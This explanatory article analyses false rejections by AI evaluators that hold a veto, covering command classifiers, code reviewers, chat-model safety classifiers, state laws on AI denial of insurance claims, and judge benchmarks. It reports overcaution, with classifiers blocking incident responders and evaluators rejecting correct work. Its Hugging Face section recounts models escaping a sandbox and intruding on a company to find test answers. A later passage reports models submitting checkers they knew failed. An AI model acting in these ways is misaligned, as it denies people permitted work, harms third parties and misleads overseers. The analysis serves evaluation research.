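# The costs of false rejections when AI evaluators hold a veto

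## What is a veto-holding AI evaluator, and why is rejection thought to be its safe error?

An AI evaluator is a system that judges the work of another system. It may be a language model that acts as a judge, a trained classifier (a program that sorts what it reads into categories such as "allow" and "block") or an automated code reviewer. Companies use evaluators when AI systems produce more than people can check. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Many evaluators hold a veto, which means they can stop an output or an action but cannot give it final approval, which stays with a person or a later check.

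Code review shows the two powers side by side. On GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, a reviewer can comment on a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), approve it or request changes. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review*, the company's AI reviewer only comments by default. Since September 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let its approval count towards the number that a repository requires, but the setting is off by default. Anthropic's reviewer neither approves nor blocks. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, it always returns a neutral result, and a team that wants to stop merges on its findings has to write its own rule that reads the count of serious bugs. That rule gives the reviewer a veto without changing its model or its findings, so whether an evaluator has a veto depends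 on the process around it.

### Three settings

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's machine. In its auto mode, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a classifier checks some of the agent's actions before they run. The agent may read files and edit code inside the project without a check, but shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive rationale cannot sway it. A first pass, instructed to "err on the side of blocking", answers only yes or no. A second pass reasons at more length about whatever the first one flagged, and blocks the command if it also flags it. Since August 2026, new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans start in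 auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox (a closed-off part of the machine where the agent can do little damage). The other 720 needed to leave it, and the reviewing agent denied seven of them.

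Chat models also have classifiers, which screen requests and answers for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe that needs little compute reads the chat model's internal activations during every exchange. Suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger classifier that looks at the question and the answer together, because an answer about food flavourings can look harmless unless the classifier also sees that the question used the phrase as code for chemical reagents. A blocked request does not always end in a refusal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, stop a cybersecurity request, the request falls back to the less capable Opus 4.8. For the later Opus 5 and 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation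 with Opus 5*, a narrow set of higher-risk requests either falls back to another model or is blocked outright.

Cloudflare, a network services company, uses an AI reviewer to check engineers' proposed changes before they are merged into the shared codebase. Up to seven specialised agents read each change, and a coordinating model weighs their findings. Under the rubric in Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the system approves an otherwise clean change with one warning, revokes any earlier approval if several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, and blocks the merge if there is a single critical finding. A human reviewer can override the block by commenting "break glass". Reimann reports in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that the reviewer flagged close to 230,000 departures from company standards over about four months and withheld approval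 because of almost 16,000 of them.

The command checkers and Cloudflare's reviewer hold somewhat more than a strict veto. If the command classifier doesn't object, the command runs without further approval, and Cloudflare's reviewer posts approvals itself. Anthropic has kept the strict form for one class of action. Under rules it calls hard denies, the classifier may never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do so must run the command themselves or leave auto mode. The difference matters for safety because an evaluator can cause harm by failing to object if actions proceed whenever it raises no objection.

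### Two errors and two rates

An evaluator that accepts or rejects work can be wrong in two ways. It can block acceptable work (a false rejection) or let through unacceptable work (a false acceptance). The table gives all four outcomes, with invented counts for 1,000 code changes.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | Correct acceptance: 912 | False rejection: 48 | 960 |
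| Bad work | False acceptance: 8 | Correct rejection: 32 | 40 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The false rejection rate is the share of acceptable work that the evaluator rejects, here 48 of 960, or 5%. The precision of rejections is the share of rejections that are correct, here 32 of 80, or 40%. A manager who hears only the first figure may be satisfied with the system, even though six in ten of the rejections that engineers receive are wrong.

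The gap arises because bad work is rare. If *b* is the share of work that is bad, *d* the share of bad work that the evaluator rejects and *f* the false rejection rate, then

precision of rejections = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *b* = 0.04, *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, this gives 0.032 / 0.08, or 40%. If *b* rises to 0.4 and the evaluator stays the same, precision rises to about 91%. Precision measured on a test set full of attacks is therefore a poor guide to precision on ordinary traffic, where attacks are few. A count of rejections alone is even less informative. The Codex reviewer denied 7 of 720 requests, about 1%, but neither rate can be calculated from that until someone judges which of the 720 were acceptable.

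These numbers depend on the evaluator's threshold, which is how much suspicion it needs before it rejects, and its discrimination, which is how well it tells good work from bad regardless of the threshold. Lowering the threshold moves work from the "accepts" column to the "rejects" column in both rows, so false acceptances fall and false rejections rise. Reducing both at once requires better discrimination.

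"False positive" has opposite meanings in different papers, so published figures need some care. For Anthropic's command classifier, the positive is a dangerous action, so a false positive is a harmless action that the classifier blocked, and the false positive rate is the false rejection rate. In *QOC DAO* (2025), which tested language models as judges of proposals in a decentralised autonomous organisation (a body that takes its decisions by rules written into software), the positive is approval, so a false positive is a proposal that the model accepted and the organisation turned down. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also treats approval as the positive, so it counts a false negative when an AI judge marks a reviewer's correct criticism of a scientific paper as incorrect. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), on approving manufacturing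 processes, avoids this ambiguity by using the terms "false accept" and "false reject".

### The case for rejection as the safe error

Suppose a process already lets some actions through, and a developer adds an evaluator that can only reject actions. The process will then let through only actions that it would have let through before, even if the evaluator is incompetent, tricked by an attacker, or misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. A rejection cannot get a harmful action past the other checks, and a mistaken acceptance has the same result as having no evaluator. A developer can therefore install one without first proving that it is trustworthy, which is a large part of the appeal.

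This guarantee applies when an evaluator is added to a process, but not when it replaces a human approver. Anthropic concedes that for someone who approves every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". The company's later experiment suggests that few people are that careful. In it, 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands that the experimenters inserted into their permission prompts, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have approved commands more readily because they had no project of their own to lose.

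The two errors also differ in how easily they can be undone. Rejected work still exists, so its author can resubmit it, revise it or take it to another judge. Anthropic describes the consequence of a wrongly blocked command as "a single retry". Acceptance can be irreversible, for example when it lets a secret leak. The company's log of agents overstepping their instructions includes deleting remote branches of a codebase after misreading a request, uploading an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and attempting to change a live database. In a more recent case, the classifier stopped commands that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

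Decision theory turns this asymmetry into a rule. Let λ be the loss from a false acceptance divided by the loss from a false rejection. If a piece of work is bad with probability *p*, accepting it has an expected loss of *p*λ and rejecting it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so rejection has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + λ). When the two errors are equally harmful, the evaluator should reject work that is more likely bad than good. With λ = 10 the threshold falls to about 9%, and with λ = 1,000 to about 0.1%. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* applies the same ratio to factory approvals, where a higher λ also narrows the range of processes that pass and makes false rejections more frequent. On this reasoning, an evaluator that often rejects good work may be working correctly.

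In *QOC DAO*, which AI evaluator does better depends on how heavily wrong approvals are weighted against wrong rejections. GPT-5, the strictest of three models, approved 3 proposals that the organisation had rejected and rejected 46 that it had accepted. GPT-4-mini wrongly approved 20 and wrongly rejected 14. *QOC DAO* counts a wrong approval as ten wrong rejections, which gives GPT-5 a weighted error total of 76 and GPT-4-mini a total of 214. If both errors count equally, GPT-4-mini does better, with 34 errors against 49. GPT-5 does better whenever a wrong approval counts for more than about 1.9 wrong rejections, so the result doesn't require a weight as high as ten, though it still depends on weights that were assumed and not measured.

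Another reason to reject some good work on purpose is to guard against attackers. Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were likely to be benign. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, and made it much wider than for any earlier model. Many jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards) only let through requests slightly beyond what the classifiers would normally allow. With a wide margin, most of those requests are harmless anyway. Anthropic expected the blocks to frustrate users but accepted this so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

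### What the argument assumes

The subset argument holds by logic alone, but concluding from it that rejection is the safe error requires five assumptions about the setting where the evaluator is used.

1. Doing nothing is harmless. If the blocked action would have prevented a loss, rejection has a victim too. Cloudflare built its "break glass" override because engineers sometimes have to ship an urgent fix, and they used it on 0.6% of merge requests in the first month of data. The benign work that Anthropic lists as open to mistaken blocks under Fable 5's safety margin includes deploying security patches and responding to incidents.

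2. Rejections are rare or cheap. One retry costs little, but a long task gives many occasions for one, and not every process allows a retry. Anthropic itself notes that even its low false rejection rate would be a serious problem if each error ended the session. At Cloudflare, Reimann reports, engineers complained about the wait for the reviewer and the extra round trip to deal with its findings.

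3. People go on respecting rejections. A veto protects only those who leave it switched on. Trębacz and colleagues found that users whom permission prompts frustrated moved to a mode without enforced limits or wrote very broad exceptions, and a sizeable minority allowed every command that began with the word "python". Those users were escaping requests for approval, not an AI evaluator's refusals, but the same exits are open to anyone whom a strict evaluator annoys.

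4. The threshold stays where its designers set it. After Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique and also flagged more harmless coding requests. Its biology classifier moved in the other direction: according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, updates after launch made it trigger on many fewer benign requests. An error rate from launch day can be out of date within weeks.

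5. Errors come to light. People tend to notice a false acceptance, because something breaks. After a false rejection the work never runs, and nobody learns that it would have been fine. Cloudflare can count its "break glass" comments, but the count leaves out engineers who thought a block was wrong and rewrote their code anyway. Without those cases nobody can work out the false rejection rate or put an honest figure on λ, and an organisation that never hears of a cost will tend to leave it out when it decides how strict the evaluator should be.

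## When is rejecting good work the more dangerous mistake?

The rule for rejecting work, that its probability *p* of being bad must exceed 1/(1 + λ), needs only the ratio of the two losses. Writing them separately shows what the defence of the veto takes for granted. Let *A* be the cost of accepting bad work and *R* the cost of rejecting good work, so that λ = *A*/*R*. Rejection is then the better choice when

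*p* > *R* / (*R* + *A*).

If *A* is 99 and *R* is 1, the evaluator should reject anything with more than a 1% chance of being bad. If *R* rises to 20 with *A* still at 99, the threshold rises to 20/119, or about 17%. At *R* = 99 it reaches 50%. If *R* is higher still, a false rejection is the worse mistake, and the evaluator should accept some work that is more likely bad than good.

Underestimating *R* can make an evaluator reject actions it should accept. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of being bad, and the true costs are *A* = 99 for accepting a bad action and *R* = 20 for rejecting a good one. Accepting the action has an expected cost of 4.95, and rejecting it has an expected cost of 19. A developer who assumed that *R* was 1 would have set the evaluator to reject anything with more than a 1% chance of being bad, so it would reject this action even though the expected cost of rejecting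 it is almost four times that of accepting it.

Taken literally, the claim that rejection does no harm means that *R* is zero. The threshold is then also zero, so the evaluator should reject everything that carries any risk, which in practice means everything. Nobody wants such an evaluator, and a company that lets its evaluator accept some work is already assuming that *R* is above zero. The remaining dispute is over how large *R* is.

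### What happens when nothing is done

*R* depends on what happens if the work does not go ahead. For a draft that its author can rewrite, *R* is a few minutes of effort. For a security patch it is much larger, because each day of delay gives attackers another chance to exploit the flaw. An urgent answer loses its value at the deadline, so a successful appeal the next day recovers nothing.

Operations are harder to judge when stopping them halfway does damage. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders from an old database to a new one, and the evaluator blocks it when half the orders have moved. The shop now has two incomplete databases, which is worse than if the agent had never started. Blocking the first command would have done little harm, but blocking a later one does a great deal, even if the two commands look almost the same. An evaluator that judges each command by itself will miss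 this difference.

*R* and *A* also depend on what alternatives people have. If the person whose request is blocked can get the same help elsewhere in ten minutes, *R* is roughly the loss of those ten minutes. Likewise, *A* is smaller when an attacker can use another tool, because blocking them prevents less harm.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. The intruder was a group of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability on a set of problems called ExploitGym, with their refusals deliberately reduced. The models escaped from their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes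 Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

Hugging Face's monitoring, which itself uses language models, had raised the alarm. The responders then had to work out what the intruder had touched from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first turned to leading models that companies host and sell access to. The analysis meant sending those models large amounts of real attack commands, malicious code and traces of the channel the attacker used to control its tools. The providers' safeguards, which Hugging Face says "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests.

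The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the intruder had reached and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, the attacker's data and the credentials in the logs also stayed within the company.

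Hugging Face did not at first name the models that had refused. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, citing Hugging Face's later technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A second article, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, names the same two. According to the technical report, the models "refused a large part of that work", which suggests that some requests went through.

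By Anthropic's own standards, Fable's refusals look like false rejections. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The benign category includes log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering (taking malicious code apart to learn how it works). Anthropic does not intend its classifiers to block these uses, and it describes any blocks as likely false rejections caused by its safety margin. However, the prohibited category includes developing or debugging malware and running the channels that control it, and the log of a real attack is full of both. Someone studying an attack may paste in the same code as someone improving one, so the benign category helps a responder only if the classifier can identify the benign use from the input it receives.

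Under this rule, a block like this can go wrong in two ways. The classifier has no information about who is asking, so it may greatly overestimate *p*. It also applies a threshold that its developers chose for ordinary traffic, where most blocked users lose a little time, and it cannot detect that this user is dealing with a break-in. Better discrimination would fix the first problem but not the second.

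Hugging Face has not said how much time it lost to the refusals before switching. The loss was probably modest, because the company had the staff and hardware to run a large model itself, and OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack and reconstructing it with open-source models when the two companies made contact. A small firm with no model of its own would have been worse off. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, advises companies to test a capable open-weight model before they need one, and not to count on a provider granting an exception during an attack. He and his co-authors make the same recommendation in a post-mortem on the incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that teams planning to use a commercial model should first try it on real malicious material.

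People drew different conclusions from the case. Hugging Face wrote, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued more bluntly in an interview for Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) that responders cannot work with tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an incident. His business is built on open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, went further and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely.

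The written statement fits the evidence best. The case shows that *R* was high for one kind of request from one kind of user, but it doesn't show how many attacks the same safeguards prevented. Sacks has a point about alternatives, since blocking a request on a hosted model achieves less if attackers can get the same help from GLM-5.2. But that argument applies only to help GLM-5.2 can provide, and the hosted models with the strictest safeguards are often more capable.

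The same kind of block can happen without an emergency. The letter *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a software team that asked Claude Code, running Fable 5, and Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, for a security review of its own open-source project. One stopped work early and the other tried to switch to a less capable model. Here *R* is the cost of any flaws the review would have found, and the team will learn that cost only if an attacker finds them first.

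### Laws against denial of care by AI

Lawmakers in several US states consider a wrong rejection the more dangerous error when the work being judged is a doctor's request for treatment. US health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it, a process called utilization review. An AI system that can deny requests at that stage holds a veto over the doctor. Rejecting a good request can leave a sick patient without care, while the main harm from accepting a bad one is wasted money, although needless treatment can also hurt patients.

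The two mistakes also harm different people. Suppose that funding a needless treatment does 10 units of harm and denying a necessary one does 90, nearly all of it to the patient. The insurer should then deny a request only if the treatment is more than 90% likely to be unnecessary. But if the insurer bears only 1 of those 90 units and considers only its own losses, it will deny any request that is more than about 9% likely to be unnecessary. An insurer can therefore minimise its own expected losses and still deny far too much care.

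California acted early, enacting SB 1120 on 28 September 2024 (DLA Piper, 2024), and the law has applied since January 2025. Under California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer's staff may approve a request, but only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny or modify it. This is almost the reverse of the usual arrangement for AI evaluators, in which the machine may reject and a person must approve.

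The law also limits how long an insurer can take to decide. An insurer normally has up to five business days after receiving the information it needs, but no more than 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. The law is less clear on whether an AI tool may approve care by itself. The ban covers denial, delay and modification, but the next sentence of the statute allows only a licensed clinician to determine medical necessity. Senator Becker, who wrote the bill, warned in The Almanac's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* (2024) that misuse of an algorithm "can lead to devastating consequences".

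WUSF's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (2026) lists laws in California and Illinois in 2024, followed by Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas in 2025. More laws came in 2026, and their wording varies. The table draws mainly on The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). The Indiana entry comes from Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* and the Colorado entry from EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare*.

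| State and law | Limit on AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana, HB 1271 | No automated tool may be the sole basis for reducing a claim on grounds of medical necessity unless a person has first reviewed the medical record | Enacted 4 March 2026 |
| Washington, SB 5395 | Only a licensed clinician may deny a request for medical necessity, and insurers may not rely solely on AI to do so | In force since 11 June 2026 |
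| Iowa, HF 2635 | AI may carry out the first review but may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Utah, SB 319 | The person who denies a request must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from elsewhere | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia, SB 444 | AI may not issue a denial until a person has carried out a review in which a clinical peer takes part | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
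| Colorado, HB26-1139 | If AI recommends a denial, a qualified person must review the case and make the final decision | Signed in 2026 |

Representative Sheila Lieder, a sponsor of Colorado's bill, explained that insurers can use AI to speed up approvals but cannot use it exclusively to deny coverage. Words like "exclusively" and "solely" still allow a system to recommend a denial that a person then signs, so how much protection a patient gets depends on how carefully that person looks. WUSF cites earlier reporting that insurers had used algorithms to deny claims rapidly, apparently with little review by a doctor. Insurers dispute such accounts, and Cigna's chief executive told Congress that AI is "never used for a denial". Insurers in Washington State must report what percentage of their denials AI aided, which will provide some evidence.

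The trend is not universal. As of early July 2026, bills in Pennsylvania and Oklahoma had not passed, and bills in New Hampshire and Louisiana had died, according to The National Law Review. The president also sought to override most state regulation of AI with an order in December 2025. The laws that have passed show how legislators weigh the two errors, but not how often AI wrongly denies care. The rate at which appeals reverse denials is better evidence of that.

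### When the harm would be catastrophic

A defender of strict evaluators can accept all of this and still argue that some harms are so large that even a high *R* hardly matters. If *A* is 1,000,000 and *R* is 20, the threshold is about 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. Raising *R* to 1,000 raises the threshold only to about 0.1%. The same formula applies to a group of rejections, which do more good than harm when their precision is greater than *R*/(*R* + *A*). If 999 of every 1,000 rejections are mistaken, precision is 0.1%, and the rejections are still justified if a false acceptance is more than 999 times as harmful as a false rejection.

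Anthropic applies this logic to its most dangerous categories. It intends Fable 5's classifiers to block every request for ransomware, self-spreading malware or sabotage of power and water systems. It also blocks help with evading security software and moving stolen data out of a network, although it acknowledges that defenders regularly use both techniques. It also blocks penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems, until Anthropic can better restrict access to users it knows to be legitimate.

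The Hugging Face intrusion gives this reply some support, because the attack began in a test that ran without the usual safeguards. Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure afterwards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production guardrails would have identified the activity as unsafe. OpenAI was judging its own product after the event, but if it is correct, the incident involved harm from missing safeguards on one side and from false rejections on the other.

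The reply works only if *A* is the harm that the rejection actually prevents. Anthropic accepts this for requests to find software flaws. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and it sees a benefit in letting the model find and fix the rest. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

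A very large *A* creates the same problem as setting *R* to zero, since a high enough guess justifies rejecting almost anything. At a threshold of 1 in 50,000, the evaluator has to distinguish a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful from one with a 1 in 100,000 chance, and developers will rarely have enough confirmed cases to check whether it can. Rejection can also be catastrophic. If ransomware is spreading through a hospital and an evaluator blocks the people trying to stop it, *R* may be as large as *A*, which puts the threshold back at 50%.

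## How often do AI evaluators reject good work, and why?

Published false rejection rates for AI evaluators run from below 1% to above 90%. The low rates come from companies' tests of their own products, which check everyday commands for signs of danger. The high rates come from experiments in which a language model judged whether work met a list of requirements. False rejection is more likely in the second task because a reviewer who has to confirm that a program is correct can find grounds for doubt in almost any program, while an ordinary command passes a danger check unless something about it looks suspicious.

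### Judging code without running it

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five language models a written requirement and a Python function, and asked whether the function met the requirement. The models could not run the code and were given no tests. The functions came from three standard collections of programming exercises: HumanEval, MBPP and the much smaller QuixBugs. Each of the more than 700 exercises had a correct solution and a version with a bug, so the experiment measured both how often the models rejected correct code and how often they accepted faulty code.

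Each model was tested with three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or a no. Another also asked for a brief explanation. With the longest, a model that answered no had to explain what was wrong and then write a corrected program. The table gives the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected.

| Model | HumanEval, yes or no | HumanEval, explain | HumanEval, explain and fix | MBPP, yes or no | MBPP, explain | MBPP, explain and fix |
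|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |

Even with the shortest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised this rate for all five models on all three collections. Asking for only an explanation had no consistent effect, and made Mistral's model more lenient.

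The longest prompt caught more bugs but also led to many more false rejections. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's false acceptances fell from 4 to 0, while its false rejections rose from 43 to 120. A lower threshold for rejecting programs would produce this pattern. The prompt requires the verdict before the explanation, so the written reasoning can't have caused the extra rejections. Being asked to find and repair a fault seems to be enough to make the model more likely to report one.

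Jin and Chen categorized 4,190 explanations that models gave for false rejections. Nearly half (48.2%) made a broad claim that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1% faulted the program for breaking a requirement nobody had stated, 13.2% claimed an error at a boundary (such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to"), and 11.7% misread the requirement. Assumptions about the type of input, imagined crashes, and complaints about speed or style were much less common. The models mostly made false claims about what the code does, and running the program could have refuted many of them.

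The explanations were unreliable in other ways. In 61 cases, GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict, and in 93% of those it rejected a program while arguing that the program was correct. When it correctly rejected a buggy program under the longest prompt, it identified the right kind of bug only 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the collection, so an engineer who receives such a rejection may look for the wrong fault.

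These rates should be treated with some caution. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and several generations have followed them. The rates also vary from run to run. In the baseline for a later test in the same paper, again with the longest prompt, Claude's rate on HumanEval was 46.0% instead of 36.0%, and Gemini's was 25.0% instead of 34.1%. Some of the rejections may be defensible, because a short requirement can have more than one plausible reading. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a model may have rejected the reference solution because it interpreted the requirement differently.

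### When work comes with an account of itself

Agents often submit an answer with a description of how they reached it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that these descriptions can lead evaluators to reject correct answers, whereas the usual worry is that a confident description will lead them to accept errors.

The 19 tasks were restaurant recommendations. In one, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The evaluator receives four candidates, seven excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. The correct version recommends Le Sel, which meets all three criteria. The faulty version recommends Chateau West, which is too expensive, and one excerpt complains about an $80 meal.

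The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews fixed and varied the assistant's account of its work. Evaluators saw no account, a four-step summary, or a walk through each criterion. In the most elaborate account, the assistant also claimed to have checked one criterion a second time, and in the faulty version this was the criterion that the restaurant failed. The researchers also varied whether each excerpt named the restaurant it described. Five models judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgments.

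The models rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations regardless of the account, and 98% of those rejections named the criterion that the restaurant actually failed. The models were much less accurate on correct recommendations. With unnamed reviews, moving from no account to the most elaborate one raised the false rejection rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next 80B from 58% to 96%. The rate rose from 53% to 75% for MiniMax M2.5 and from 37% to 58% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. It rose less for two frontier models from Anthropic, from 22% to 30% for Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Opus 4.7.

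Chen and colleagues classified the reasons that the models gave for all 934 false rejections. When the reviews did not include restaurant names, about 60% of the reasons were that the model could not tell which restaurant a review described and so could not confirm the recommendation. Adding the names eliminated that reason and cut false rejections from 592 to 342. The problem came from how the evidence was presented, and a pipeline that gathers every complaint about price into one list without recording who each complaint is about would recreate it.

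Even with every review labelled with a name, Qwen's false rejection rate rose from 25% to 65% as the account grew more elaborate, and Gemma's rose from 5% to 30%. In about half of the remaining rejections, the model treated "not proven" as "wrong" and turned down a restaurant because no review confirmed one of the criteria. A longer account makes more claims, so an evaluator that demands proof of each one has more chances to find one unproven. In most of the other half, the model cited real evidence against the restaurant but gave it too much weight.

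Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates a change in discrimination from a change in threshold. Let *H* be the share of bad work that an evaluator rejects and *F* its false rejection rate, and let *z* convert a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A more negative *c* means that the evaluator needs less suspicion to reject. Across all five models, with unnamed reviews, the most elaborate account moved *c* from −0.94 to −1.58, while *d′* stayed between 2.2 and 2.7. Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts made the evaluators stricter without making them worse at telling good from bad. The evidence about threshold is solid, but the evidence about discrimination is thin because the planted errors were so easy that the models missed only about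 4 in 285 even without an account. Since *z* changes steeply near 100%, those few misses have a large influence on *d′*. If the errors were harder to find, a smooth account might do the harm that people feared.

Chen and colleagues calculate that, when correct and faulty work are equally common, the extra strictness that a detailed account produces is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does about fifteen times as much harm as a false rejection. Most real work is good, which raises that threshold. If 4% of the work is bad, as in the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, good work outnumbers bad by 24 to 1 and the threshold rises to about 360 times.

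Ignoring low-confidence rejections would help filter out mistakes for only some models. Gemma's average reported confidence was 75.6 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91.3 when it correctly accepted one. For Qwen, which made the most mistakes, the averages were nearly equal, at 94.4 and 94.9.

The tasks all cover one subject, and the two steadiest models come from the same developer, so the experiment cannot show what makes an evaluator resistant. But it suggests that hiding an agent's explanations from the evaluator, as Anthropic does with its command classifier, might prevent many false rejections by a model like Qwen.

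### Checkers that reject everything

Sometimes a language model writes a program to judge work in its place. The program applies the same rules to every piece of work, including any rule the model got wrong. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write such checkers for 222 tasks. Each task required an agent to call the right software tools, change records in a simulated bank or shop, or repair code. The researchers then tested the checkers on 4,993 hidden examples, of which 1,566 were acceptable solutions. Many of these differed from the standard solution in ways the task allowed.

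Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of bad solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of good ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, rejecting 94.6% of bad solutions and accepting 67.4% of good ones. Some good solutions failed because the checker crashed or ran out of time, but every model's checkers explicitly rejected more than half of the good solutions that failed.

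A minority of checkers made nearly all the false rejections, which an average like this doesn't show. Yin and colleagues found that in each of four further batches of checkers by GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 checkers rejected every solution they received, good or bad. These checkers accounted for 93.3% to 95.5% of all false rejections. In earlier records from nine models, the share was between 87.9% and 96.0%. Unlike a random error, this kind of rejection can't be overcome by an agent trying again or submitting a better solution.

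In one task, an agent had to submit a credit card application and record why a customer was closing an account. The checker's list of permitted tools left out a harmless query that only reads a customer's past disputes, so it treated any use of that query as an unauthorised change and rejected all nine valid solutions. Another checker had to count the office items in a shopping order, but its keyword list did not include headphones. It counted two items instead of three and also rejected every valid solution.

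The models could have caught these mistakes by testing a checker before submitting it. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checkers from 12 tasks. In eight cases, the model had tried only solutions that its mistaken rule allowed, so the tests passed even though the rule was wrong. In the other eight, it never got a valid solution to pass, acknowledged this in its final message, and submitted the checker anyway. The researchers picked these cases to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each kind is.

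Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high did not solve the problem, changing its overall score by about one point or less. At high effort, the model also used up its allowance of 20 test runs far more often, which can leave none for testing the finished checker. With one set of agent software, it did so in 77 of 127 tasks, compared with 4 at low effort. The agent software made a larger difference. Checkers written by Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus accepted 57.6% of good solutions when the model worked in a simple common framework, and 34.0% when it worked in Codex. A false rejection rate therefore applies to the whole set-up, and quoting it for the model alone can mislead.

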